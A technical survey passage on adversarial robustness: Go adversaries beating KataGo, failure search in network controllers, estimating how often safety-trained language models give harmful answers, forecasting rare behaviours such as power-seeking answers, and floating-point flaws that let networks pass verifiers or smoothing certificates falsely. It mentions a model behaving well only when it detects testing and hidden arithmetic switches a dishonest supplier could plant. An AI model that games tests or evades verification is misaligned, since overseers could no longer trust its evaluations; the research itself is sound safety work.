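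The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented such passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. But when they repeated the training against the patched program, they obtained a different adversary, which leads KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group and then captures it. This *cyclic* adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo, but at ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

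The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs. Its training used about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's. In the games the adversary won, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

Ordinary play had not exposed this weakness. KataGo had been public since 2019, many enthusiasts and professionals used it, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited it in this way. This suggests that such positions are rare in normal games, though it does not give an exact failure rate. KataGo's own training games were also a poor test, because an opponent with the same weakness has no reason to aim for a ring.

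Without retraining, the cyclic adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A Go expert on the team studied its games and then, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time. A person can only do that if the losing positions share a recognisable pattern that allows many different moves, so the failures are not limited to a short list of exact move sequences.

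### Three attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's official training run began playing 0.08 per cent of its practice games from cyclic positions. By May 2023, this seemed to have stopped the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against the new network at only 32 visits. But after further training, the adversary won 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

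Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later KataGo networks that had trained on such positions for longer. They also tried two repairs. First, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary against KataGo and training KataGo against that adversary. Second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board step by step, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that local processing might explain why the program misjudges large rings.

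| Network under attack | Visits per move | Games won by an adversary trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| original, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| trained on cyclic positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| the same training continued, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| the same network, different adversary | 4,096 | 65% |
| the same training continued, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| nine rounds of attack and repair | 512 | 81% |
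| the same network, different adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Adversaries still beat every repaired version. Most of the successful ones still used rings, but varied their size, location or the stones inside them. People find these variations equally easy to defend against, so KataGo had apparently not learned the general idea behind the defence, which a novice can pick up. The 91 per cent result came from a new kind of mistake, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The vision transformer also lost, so convolution is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training by self-play is.

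Nobody seems to have fixed KataGo's weakness to adversaries yet. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists it among the known imperfections of such programs. Search methods now need less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one that looks for game settings where a policy plays badly and does so without training an adversary or using gradients.

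### Learned network controllers

In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) looked for failures in three policies that manage computer networks. Sage sets how fast a computer sends data, Pensieve chooses the picture quality of streamed video, and Park assigns jobs to servers. Their search program, ReGuard, runs the policy in an emulator or simulator and sets the network conditions step by step, within limits that an operator considers realistic. It does not need the policy's weights.

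A policy can do badly simply because the network is down, so ReGuard searches for conditions that produce high *regret*, the gap between the policy's performance and the best that a reference method achieves under the same conditions. The references are mostly established hand-written rules. For Sage, the average gap was 1.66 per cent on ordinary network traces, 40.66 per cent under random conditions and 63.84 per cent under the conditions ReGuard found. Most of the increase therefore came from moving to random conditions, before any search. For Park, the gap was 0.29 per cent on ordinary workloads and 43.49 per cent under the conditions ReGuard found, while the best rival search method found a gap of only 7.05 per cent. Pensieve's gap under the conditions ReGuard found was about 7 times as large as under random conditions and over 5,600 times as large as on ordinary traces.

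On ordinary workloads, Park sent 5.6 per cent of jobs to one slow server. Under ReGuard's workloads, it sent 76.3 per cent there, although at least one fast server was idle at 98 per cent of the decisions.

Hè and colleagues prove that the regret ReGuard finds is close to the worst possible if its search is nearly optimal and its reference methods are nearly as good as the best policy in the comparison class. They do not prove that the search is nearly optimal. Each case ReGuard finds gives only a lower bound on how badly the policy can do.

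They then repaired the policies without retraining them. ReGuard compares the policy's actions with those of the better method and derives simple rules that correct the policy in risky states. The first set of rules closed between 79 and 85 per cent of the gap. They ran the search again on the protected policies, added what it found and derived new rules. After three rounds, the gap that a new search could find had fallen from 63.8 to 3.8 per cent for Sage and from 33.5 to 2.4 per cent for Park.

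### Does repair shrink the failure set or move it?

The two sets of experiments seem to give opposite results. Repairs to KataGo kept failing against new adversaries, while repairs to the network controllers left less and less for a new search to find. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacked a neural network that corrects errors in a quantum computer. Training on the discovered failures cut the attack's success rate from 91.2 to 16.2 per cent, but, as with KataGo, a newly trained attacker found a different weak point, which accounted for most of its successes.

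When a new search finds a different failure after retraining, the retraining may have created that failure, or it may have been there all along. One can check by trying the new attack on the old policy. In the nine-round experiment, adversaries trained against later versions of KataGo generally beat the earlier versions too, and the last adversary beat every version even when KataGo searched heavily. So most of the later weaknesses were already present in earlier versions, and each round of retraining had removed only some of them.

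Retraining on difficult conditions can also worsen performance on ordinary ones. When Hè and colleagues retrained the network controllers this way instead of adding rules, the gap on ordinary traces grew by up to 81 per cent for Park and roughly fifteenfold for Sage. Retraining changes weights that can affect a network's behaviour on every input, whereas a rule acts only in the states that trigger it.

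A repair that works against one search method may still leave many failures for another to find. Against the network from the nine-round experiment, one new adversary won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The network was not nearly immune at higher visit counts, however, because the last adversary from the nine rounds won 42 per cent at 65,536 visits. The success of the networking repairs also depends on the search method. ReGuard's rules for Sage closed 98.5 per cent of the gap on conditions found by one rival method, but its rules for Pensieve closed only 22 per cent of the gap on conditions found by another.

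Progress can also be measured by how much computation attack and defence require. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, and their repairs increased the amount needed to find new attacks. But the adversary that won 81 per cent of its games used less than 5 per cent of the computation spent on the network it beat. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, which limited how many kinds of attack KataGo could train on. Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways of generating varied attacks might eventually make the program robust.

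### Rare failures are not null failures

None of these failures was confined to a set of probability zero. Go has a finite number of possible states, about 10¹⁷², so a uniform distribution gives each one positive probability. In the driving and humanoid experiments, random tests found failures, though rarely. For Sage, random network conditions were enough to reveal a large gap.

The search by Uesato and colleagues picks one start from n random candidates. Like any search that draws at random and keeps the worst, it could not have found a null set of failures. It can raise the ordinary failure rate at most n-fold, because the chosen start can lead to failure only if at least one candidate would. Raising the humanoid's failure rate roughly 3,000-fold therefore required at least that many candidates per run. Screening them takes little compute because the predictor does it without running the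 simulator.

The Go adversary created positions that KataGo almost never reaches in self-play, rather than selecting from games KataGo would have played anyway. Even a perfectly measured self-play failure rate therefore puts no useful bound on the failure rate against such an opponent. ReGuard likewise went outside the recorded traces, to conditions with little or no probability under the traces' distribution.

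### How often language models produce rare outputs

Language models usually generate text by random sampling, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer on one try and a harmful one on another. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without a jailbreak. For each request, they first generated one answer by always choosing the most likely next token, then sampled 10,000 answers at random.

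| Model | Harmful in the single answer | Harmful at least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated attempts alone were enough to find failures here, since nobody searched for a better prompt. Another model judged the answers, so some may be misclassified.

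Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This works only if the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can, which is a form of the absolute continuity condition from the first section. With 500 samples, they could then measure probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. At that probability, ordinary sampling would produce an average of one harmful answer in every twenty batches of 500.

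An estimate of how likely a prompt is to produce a harmful answer may not hold for rewordings of that prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make a harmful answer more likely. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give one rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent.

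### Forecasting from a small test

A developer may test a thousand prompts before releasing a model that will receive billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the worst cases in the larger set from the smaller one. For each test prompt, they measure the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, even if no sampled answer has yet done so. Let Q(n) be the level that only one prompt in n reaches. Their method assumes that, for large n,

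−ln Q(n) = C·n⁻ᵏ,

where C and k are positive constants that they fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test. The form comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples.

Suppose −ln Q(n) is 20 for n = 100 and 10 for n = 1,000. It halves with each tenfold increase in n, so the forecast is 5 for n = 10,000 and 2.5 for n = 100,000. The corresponding values of Q(n) are about 2 in a billion, 5 in 100,000, 0.7 per cent and 8 per cent. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably show no failures, while the worst of 100,000 prompts would fail about one time in twelve.

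Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all their settings for this task, forecasts were that close 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts, not just the riskiest, gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time. They also forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions.

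The total risk across many prompts can be high even when the risk from each one is low. If each of 500,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 99.3 per cent. The forecasts also include this combined risk.

But the method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as later prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt to the model, which would break this assumption. They also caution against relying on search alone, because it can find failures too rare to matter in practice and can miss others by searching the wrong inputs.

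### Estimating failures without finding them

Importance sampling needs examples of failure, so it doesn't work when the search for them fails. The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from a network's internal structure instead. One of its proposed methods starts with a normal distribution over inputs and follows it through the network, replacing the true distribution of activations at each layer with the normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance. The distribution at the last layer gives an estimated probability of failure, even if nobody has seen a failing input.

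Such an estimate could help identify a model that behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. If the model fails to detect a test once in a trillion times, testers will probably never see it misbehave, but it is still more likely to misbehave than an honest model. The estimate would only need to be accurate enough to reveal this difference.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared both approaches on small language models with one, two and four layers. They drew random text from eight simple distributions and estimated how often a given token would be the model's top choice. To get reference probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution, and kept tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs. The rarest tokens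 would turn up only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so their reference probabilities are rough.

Two methods used importance sampling, with gradients to find inputs that favour the token. A third, which needs no examples, split the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and treated them as independent. It could then combine each of n samples of one part with each of n samples of the other, and so get n² artificial samples from n real ones. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

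p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, and one ten times too high costs 1.4. Importance sampling did best on average, the method of artificial samples came next, and both beat ordinary sampling. The Alignment Research Center likewise acknowledged in 2024 that its approach had not yet outperformed importance sampling.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same problem by splitting a rare event into stages. The method sets a series of rising scores and estimates the chance of reaching each one from the one before. With eight stages that each have a one in ten chance, the whole event has a probability of one in 100 million, but each stage is common enough to measure with a modest sample.

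Wu and Hilton also give an example where any method that needs a failing input cannot work. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit string that nobody knows how to reverse, and one particular string counts as a failure. Finding an input that produces that string is infeasible, but if the hash behaves like a random function, the string's probability is easy to estimate at 2⁻²⁵⁶. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, because it uses the failing inputs that a search has found. If estimates based on a model's internal structure become accurate enough, training the model to lower them could also reduce failures that no search has found.

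## Why floating-point arithmetic weakens guarantees over the real numbers

Experiments test the program that runs, but proofs about learned policies usually assume real-number inputs and exact arithmetic. Computers mostly use *floating-point numbers*, which have a fixed number of digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. The common 32-bit format, float32, has about 4.3 billion of them. Any finite set of real numbers is a null set, so a statement can hold for almost every real number and be false for every number the computer can use.

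Every finite floating-point number is rational, so a classifier that errs at exactly the nonzero rationals is correct almost everywhere over the real numbers but wrong on a computer at every input except zero. Conversely, a policy that failed at exactly the irrational numbers would never fail on a computer, even though it would fail almost everywhere over the real numbers.

Continuity removes this problem, because the open-set theorem covers every input, including the machine numbers, but it does not remove rounding error. A computer rounds the result of each operation to a number that its format can represent, so the running program computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. The activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), increases with x over the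 real numbers. In float32, however, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286, so a proof that relies on SoftSign never decreasing does not cover the float32 version.

### A derivative that is wrong at every machine number

Machine-learning libraries compute gradients for training with *automatic differentiation*, which applies the chain rule to each operation in a program. The ReLU function, max(0, x), has no derivative at x = 0, so libraries assign it a value there, usually 0. This choice can produce a wrong derivative even for a smooth function. For example, max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but automatic differentiation returns 0 at x = 0.

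For a large class of programs, automatic differentiation is correct at almost every real input. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, show that this guarantee can be worthless on a computer. If there are k machine numbers, their program adds up k terms, one for each machine number c:

λx + (1/k − λ) · [max(0, x − c) − max(0, c − x)].

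The bracket equals x − c, so each term is a straight line with slope 1/k, and the whole program has slope 1. But at x = c, automatic differentiation assigns both rectifiers a derivative of 0 and returns λ for that term instead of 1/k. It differentiates the other k − 1 terms correctly, so its total is 1 − 1/k + λ.

Every machine number is the c of one term, so the computed derivative is wrong at all of them unless λ = 1/k. With λ = 1/k − 2, the computed derivative is −1 at every machine number, and gradient descent would increase the function. Lee and colleagues give the computed slope as λ, which leaves out the other terms, but λ is arbitrary, so the computed derivative can still take any value. Nobody would write this program by accident, because for float32 it would need over eight billion rectifiers.

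### How biases repair the guarantee

Lee and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for ordinary networks in which each unit has its own *bias*, an adjustable number that the network adds to the unit's input before applying the activation function. In these networks, automatic differentiation returns the true derivative at every parameter setting where the output has one, so the set of settings with an incorrect derivative is empty, not just null.

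Suppose a rectifier's input is exactly zero, and let g be the rate at which the network's output changes with that rectifier's output. Raising the rectifier's bias turns it on and changes the network's output at rate g, while lowering the bias leaves it off and the output unchanged. If the network has a derivative there, the two rates must agree, so g is 0. Automatic differentiation multiplies its chosen value for the rectifier's derivative by g, so the choice makes no difference. The argument fails for max(0, x) − max(0, −x) because no parameter changes one rectifier's input without changing the other's.

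A network with biases can still have parameter settings at which no derivative exists. These make up at most a fraction n/|M| of the settings that the computer can represent, where |M| is the number of machine numbers and n is the total number of kinks in the activation functions (one per rectifier). The proof fixes every parameter except one unit's bias. At most one value of that bias puts the unit's input exactly at a given kink, so each kink accounts for at most one in every |M| settings.

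With 1,000 rectifiers, the upper bound on the share of settings without a derivative is about one in 4.3 million for float32, but 1.5 per cent for a 16-bit format. Some networks reach half of this bound, so it cannot be tightened by more than a factor of two. Even at those settings, automatic differentiation returns a Clarke subgradient if the library uses 0 or 1 for the rectifier's derivative at zero.

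Convolutional layers usually share each bias among several outputs, so the theorem does not cover them. For fully connected and convolutional layers without biases, the incorrect set can be non-empty, but a similar bound limits its size. All these results assume that automatic differentiation itself introduces no rounding errors.

### The derivative of ReLU at zero

Another theorem concerns a whole training run. If a developer draws the starting weights and the step size at random from continuous distributions, then with probability one, training produces the same sequence of weights whatever value the library uses for ReLU's derivative at zero. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, tested this in float32 by training two copies of a network on MNIST with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, setting this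 derivative to 0 in one copy and 1 in the other.

The two copies had identical weights until step 65, when the input to one rectifier was exactly zero and the weights diverged. A repeat of the run with the value 0 matched the original, so nothing else in the software had caused the difference. In 64-bit arithmetic, the two copies did not diverge even over many passes through the data.

A rough calculation suggests that step 65 was not a fluke. The first hidden layer had 2,000 rectifiers and each step used 128 images, so that layer alone had 256,000 rectifier inputs per step. Float32 numbers between 1/2 and 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. If the probability that an input rounds to exactly zero is about equal to this spacing, the chance of at least one zero is about 1.5 per cent per step, or nearly 80 per cent over 100 steps. Bertoin and colleagues say that rounding "thickens" a negligible set.

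They also drew 1,000 random weight settings for a smaller network and checked whether the choice between 0 and 1 changed the gradient anywhere on MNIST.

| Precision | Weight settings affected | Median size of the change, relative to the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 100% | 117 times |
| 32 bits | 40% | 25 times |
| 64 bits | 0% | no change |

The bound n/|M| applies to a single input, so for 60,000 training images it becomes 60,000 times as large. For this network in float32, that is just over 1 per cent, far below the measured 40 per cent. The two figures do not conflict, partly because they weight parameter settings differently. Lee and colleagues point to a more basic reason, that the bound assumes the gradient is calculated exactly.

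A wrong gradient can spoil training, though it is not itself a failure of the finished policy. When Bertoin and colleagues trained the image network VGG11 on CIFAR-10 in float32, using values beyond ±0.1 for the derivative at zero lowered its test accuracy. With ResNet18, values above 0.2 made training almost impossible. The usual choice of 0 worked best. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, removed the effect on VGG11's accuracy even though it made the affected weight settings more common in float32, so the harm does not depend only on how often training encounters those settings.

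### Verified networks that fail when they run

A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove a property of a network, for example that no permitted change to an image changes its label. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked networks that a verifier called MIPVerify had certified. MIPVerify is *complete*, meaning that it should always find either a proof or a counterexample, but it does not account for rounding. The attack had three steps:

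1. Dim an image until the verifier still certifies it but rejects a version whose brightness is lower by less than one part in ten million of the original.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted change that brings a wrong label closest to winning.
3. Add random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel, within the permitted range, until rounding errors make the wrong label win.

Jia and Rinard tried this attack on 32 images from MNIST and 32 from CIFAR-10, using five PyTorch implementations of convolution that compute the same function in exact arithmetic. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Successes ranged from 8 of 64 for one implementation to 32 of 64 for another, which is faster but makes larger rounding errors.

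The attacked images were at the very edge of what the verifier would certify. Jia and Rinard warn that leaving a small gap, such as certifying changes of up to 0.1 per pixel but promising safety only up to 0.09999, guarantees nothing, because the size of the rounding errors depends on the network.

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) examines a formally verified certifier that calculates exactly but assumes that the network does too. For three ordinary float32 networks, Murray found false certificates only for input changes of total length up to about 2 × 10⁻⁶. An attack on the certified test images found none at the standard sizes, which are over 70,000 times as large.

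Murray then added a million to the output of every unit in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and cancelled the effect of this addition in the next layer. In exact arithmetic, this hardly changes the network, and the certificates stay the same. But float32 numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding destroys the finer detail in the units' outputs. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the certified distance that the network labelled differently. Similar changes to networks for Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 produced 204 and 370 false certificates.

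### When the computer changes the prediction

Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of additions. In float32, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, so (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 0, whereas (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 is 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, both are 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) hid sums like these in an MNIST network. Each one changed the network's predictions when the computer used a particular precision or order of addition.

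One network labelled 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. Another network's accuracy depended on the order of addition, which software often changes for speed. With PyTorch on a graphics processor, its accuracy was 0.11 per cent when it processed one image at a time and 98.11 per cent with ten at a time.

The hardest switch to detect added 512 ones, then added 2²⁴, then subtracted 2²⁴. In that order the result is 512, but if 2²⁴ comes first, rounding discards each 1 added to it and the result is 0. None of the eight hardware and software set-ups in the test triggered this switch, though another set-up might.

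Szász and colleagues ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers on these networks. All ten missed both the switch that depended on precision and the one with 512 ones. Four detected a switch of intermediate difficulty, which one of the set-ups triggered, and all ten detected the easiest. Several of these verifiers account for their own rounding errors when bounding the network's output in exact arithmetic, but that output can differ from what the running program computes.

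A verifier can avoid the mistake if the program always uses the same order of addition and the same precision, and the verifier follows both. Otherwise, bounds calculated for one order may not contain the result of another. An honestly trained network is unlikely to contain such a switch, but one from an untrusted supplier might.

### A margin larger than the rounding error

Continuity can still give a guarantee if the policy's winning label leads by a large enough margin. Let m(x) be that label's score minus another label's at input x, and suppose this difference changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. In exact arithmetic, if m(x) is greater than Lε, the winning label stays ahead of the other at every input within ε of x.

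No such L exists for the rounded program, because rounding can change its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the L of the exact network and bounds the rounding error separately. Let m̂ be the lead that the running program computes. If m̂ differs from m by at most E₀ at x, and by at most E₁ anywhere within ε of x, then for every machine input x′ within ε,

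m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E₁ ≥ m(x) − Lε − E₁ ≥ m̂(x) − E₀ − Lε − E₁.

The label is therefore safe if m̂(x) is greater than Lε + E₀ + E₁ for every competing label. To calculate E₀ and E₁, Murray follows the error through the network. Each layer can amplify the error it receives and adds new rounding error in proportion to the size of its inputs. The method also checks that no number grows too large for the format. The error bound for each layer's sums of products holds for any order of addition, although Murray's computer-checked proof covers only one fixed order. The arithmetic must still use the precision that the certificate assumes.

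This certifier rejected every false certificate Murray had found, and it certified nothing on the deliberately altered networks at the standard sizes. On ordinary networks, its overhead varied widely. For the results in the last column of the table, the certifier also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic to measure its errors more precisely.

| Test images | Certified assuming exact arithmetic | Certified for float32 | Certified for float32 with 64-bit measurements |
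|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The error bound grows with the length of the input, and a CIFAR-10 image is about 207 times as long as the change being certified, compared with 35 times for handwritten characters. The size of the network does not explain the loss on CIFAR-10, because a network with the same architecture lost only 1.16 percentage points on the characters. With 16-bit numbers, the error bounds are so large that the method certified no inputs.

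### Verifying the arithmetic itself

The other approach is to verify the program with the arithmetic it uses. If a function has a single float32 input, a computer can try every value, as Manino and colleagues did to check properties of activation functions. But two inputs have about 2⁶⁴ combinations, which would take nearly 600 years to check at a billion per second.

Larger programs need tools that can reason about many inputs at once. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 C programs, from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They already knew, or had checked, whether each program met its requirements. Each verifier had up to 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, the verifiers gave the right answer for 11 per cent of programs, a wrong one for 3 per cent and no answer for the rest. The average success rate was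 42 per cent on single layers but 3 per cent on networks trained by reinforcement learning.

The verifier CBMC gave the most right answers, 371, but also raised 121 false alarms. PeSCo reported ten unsafe programs as safe, which is more dangerous than a false alarm. ESBMC gave 162 right answers and no wrong ones. Its 2025 version gave 231 right answers but ten wrong ones, while the 2026 version gave no wrong answers but only 114 right ones.

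Rounding can also remove failures. For 2 of 208 requirements that earlier tools had found to be violated, Manino and colleagues could not reproduce any of the known counterexamples in the C version of the network.

A network can also use simpler arithmetic that makes rounding errors harmless. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting the activations to multiples of one fixed step and the weights to multiples of another. Every exact sum of their products is then a multiple of the product of the two steps. If the computer's error is always less than half that amount, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum, whatever the order of addition. The running network then computes the same function as the verified one, so the proof covers every input the program can receive within the certified region.

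## Methods whose guarantees cover every input

If a program's arithmetic has no rounding errors, a proof about the policy also holds for the running program, but someone still has to produce the proof. Four methods can extend a guarantee from most inputs to every input without assuming that the failure set is open. Randomized smoothing and self-correction query a policy at random inputs near or related to the given one, so an adversary who picks the given input cannot pick the queries. Region-wide verification computes bounds on a network's output that hold for every input in a region. Self-proving models attach a proof to each answer, and a checker rejects any answer whose proof is invalid.

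### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier g from any base classifier f. To classify an input x, g makes many copies of x, adds Gaussian noise of scale σ to every coordinate of each copy, and returns the label that f gives most often. Because Gaussian noise has a density, a noisy copy has probability zero of landing in any given set of measure zero. Changing f on such a set therefore does not change g at any input.

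The earlier classifier of positive and negative numbers, f, errs at every nonzero rational. A noisy copy of x is irrational with probability one, so f labels it correctly. If x is positive, more than half of its noisy copies are also positive, so the smoothed classifier g returns "positive". The same argument applies to negative x, so g is right at every nonzero number, including the rationals.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, calculate how far the label of g is sure to extend. Suppose there are two labels and f gives label A to a noisy copy of x with probability p, where p is above 1/2. Then g returns A at every input closer to x than

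R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius R is 1.16.

The proof considers the least favourable f when x moves by a distance d. Among all classifiers that give A probability p before the move, the one that gives A the lowest probability afterwards has a flat boundary perpendicular to the move, at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. For this classifier, the probability of A after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above 1/2 while d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). The probability falls to exactly 1/2 when d reaches σΦ⁻¹(p), so nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone.

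For the rational-number classifier at a positive x, p is Φ(x/σ), so R equals x. This is the exact distance from x to zero, where the correct label changes.

If p = 1, the radius is infinite. Cohen and colleagues point out that this can happen only if f returns A almost everywhere, because Gaussian noise can reach every part of the space. The smoothed classifier then returns A everywhere. Unlike the open-set theorem, this argument doesn't need f to be continuous.

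But smoothing can introduce mistakes. Suppose the correct label is 1 between −0.1 and 0.1 and 0 elsewhere, and σ = 1. Only 8 per cent of noisy copies of the input 0 stay between −0.1 and 0.1, so g returns 0 there even if f is right at every input. To avoid such mistakes, σ must be small enough that the noise usually leaves the correct label unchanged, and this limits R.

### The cost of smoothing

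Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues replace it with a lower limit that they estimate from 100,000 noisy copies of the input. The limit is valid with 99.9 per cent confidence. On ImageNet, this took 110 seconds per image. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit is only 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ. A million copies would raise the radius to 4.35σ.

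The table gives their results on ImageNet, using the best σ for each radius. A change of length 1 could alter each of 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps out of 255.

| Radius | Correct, with a certificate for this radius | Correct on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The certificate guarantees that g keeps the same label within the radius, but not that the label is correct. It also applies to the exact g, which the program only estimates. With 100 noisy copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12 per cent of images because no label had a large enough lead. An attacker can cause an abstention without leaving the certified radius by moving the image to a point where f assigns two labels to the noisy copies almost equally often.

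The radius also measures only changes added to the input. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, describes smoothing guarantees as covering additive perturbations at a chosen confidence level. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees looks like a small change to a person but can be a large one when measured pixel by pixel. The meaning of the radius also depends on the space in which the developer adds the noise. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) warns that a radius for changes to a sound wave does not make the same claim as an equal radius for changes to features computed from it. Processing the sound after adding the noise can change the size of the perturbation by orders of magnitude.

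Mistakes in the code can also invalidate a certificate. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) examined the released code of a method that discards noisy copies on which the base classifier is not confident. The code calculated p from the remaining copies, but the theorem requires p to be calculated from all copies. Suppose the classifier is confident on 60 per cent of copies and assigns label A to 99 per cent of those. The code would use p = 0.99, which gives a radius of 2.33σ, but the correct value is 0.594, which gives only 0.24σ.

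### False certificates from rounding

Smoothing cannot correct the rational-number classifier on a computer, because every noisy copy of the input is rational. The program would certify wrong labels with the same radius as before.

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, found a problem that makes the radius itself false. Their base classifier returns 1 if

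(x − a) + a = x

and 0 otherwise, where a = 210/255. In exact arithmetic it always returns 1. On a computer, the equation can fail because of rounding, but it nearly always holds when x is itself the rounded sum of a and some noise. The classifier can therefore recognise noisy copies of a.

With σ = 0.5, all 100,000 noisy copies of a got label 1, and the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26. A sharper statistical bound would have certified 1.9. The input 0 is about 0.82 from a, well inside the certified radius, but only 46 per cent of its noisy copies got label 1, so the smoothed classifier returns label 0 there.

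The effect is stronger for images because every pixel provides more evidence of which image a noisy copy came from. For a CIFAR-10 image with at least half its 3,072 values above 4/255, Voráček and Hein can find a second image that differs by at most 2/255 in each value but shares almost none of its noisy copies. The probability that a noisy copy of the first image could also have come from the second is at most 0.99^1536, or about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The theorem relies on nearby inputs having overlapping distributions of noisy copies, and these two distributions hardly overlap.

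They used this to build a classifier with a certified radius of 3 around each of 1,000 test images, although it failed on an input within a distance of 1 of each image. They warn that a dishonest company could combine this classifier with an ordinary network and use the false certificates only on test images that the company knew in advance.

Their repair rounds every noisy value to a whole brightness level before it reaches the base classifier. They calculate the probability of each level to high precision and draw the levels directly, using random 64-bit integers. Noisy copies of different images then come from the same set of whole numbers, with almost exactly the probabilities that the theorem assumes. For 100,000 copies of an ImageNet image, the chance that any value differs from an exact draw is below 4 in a million.

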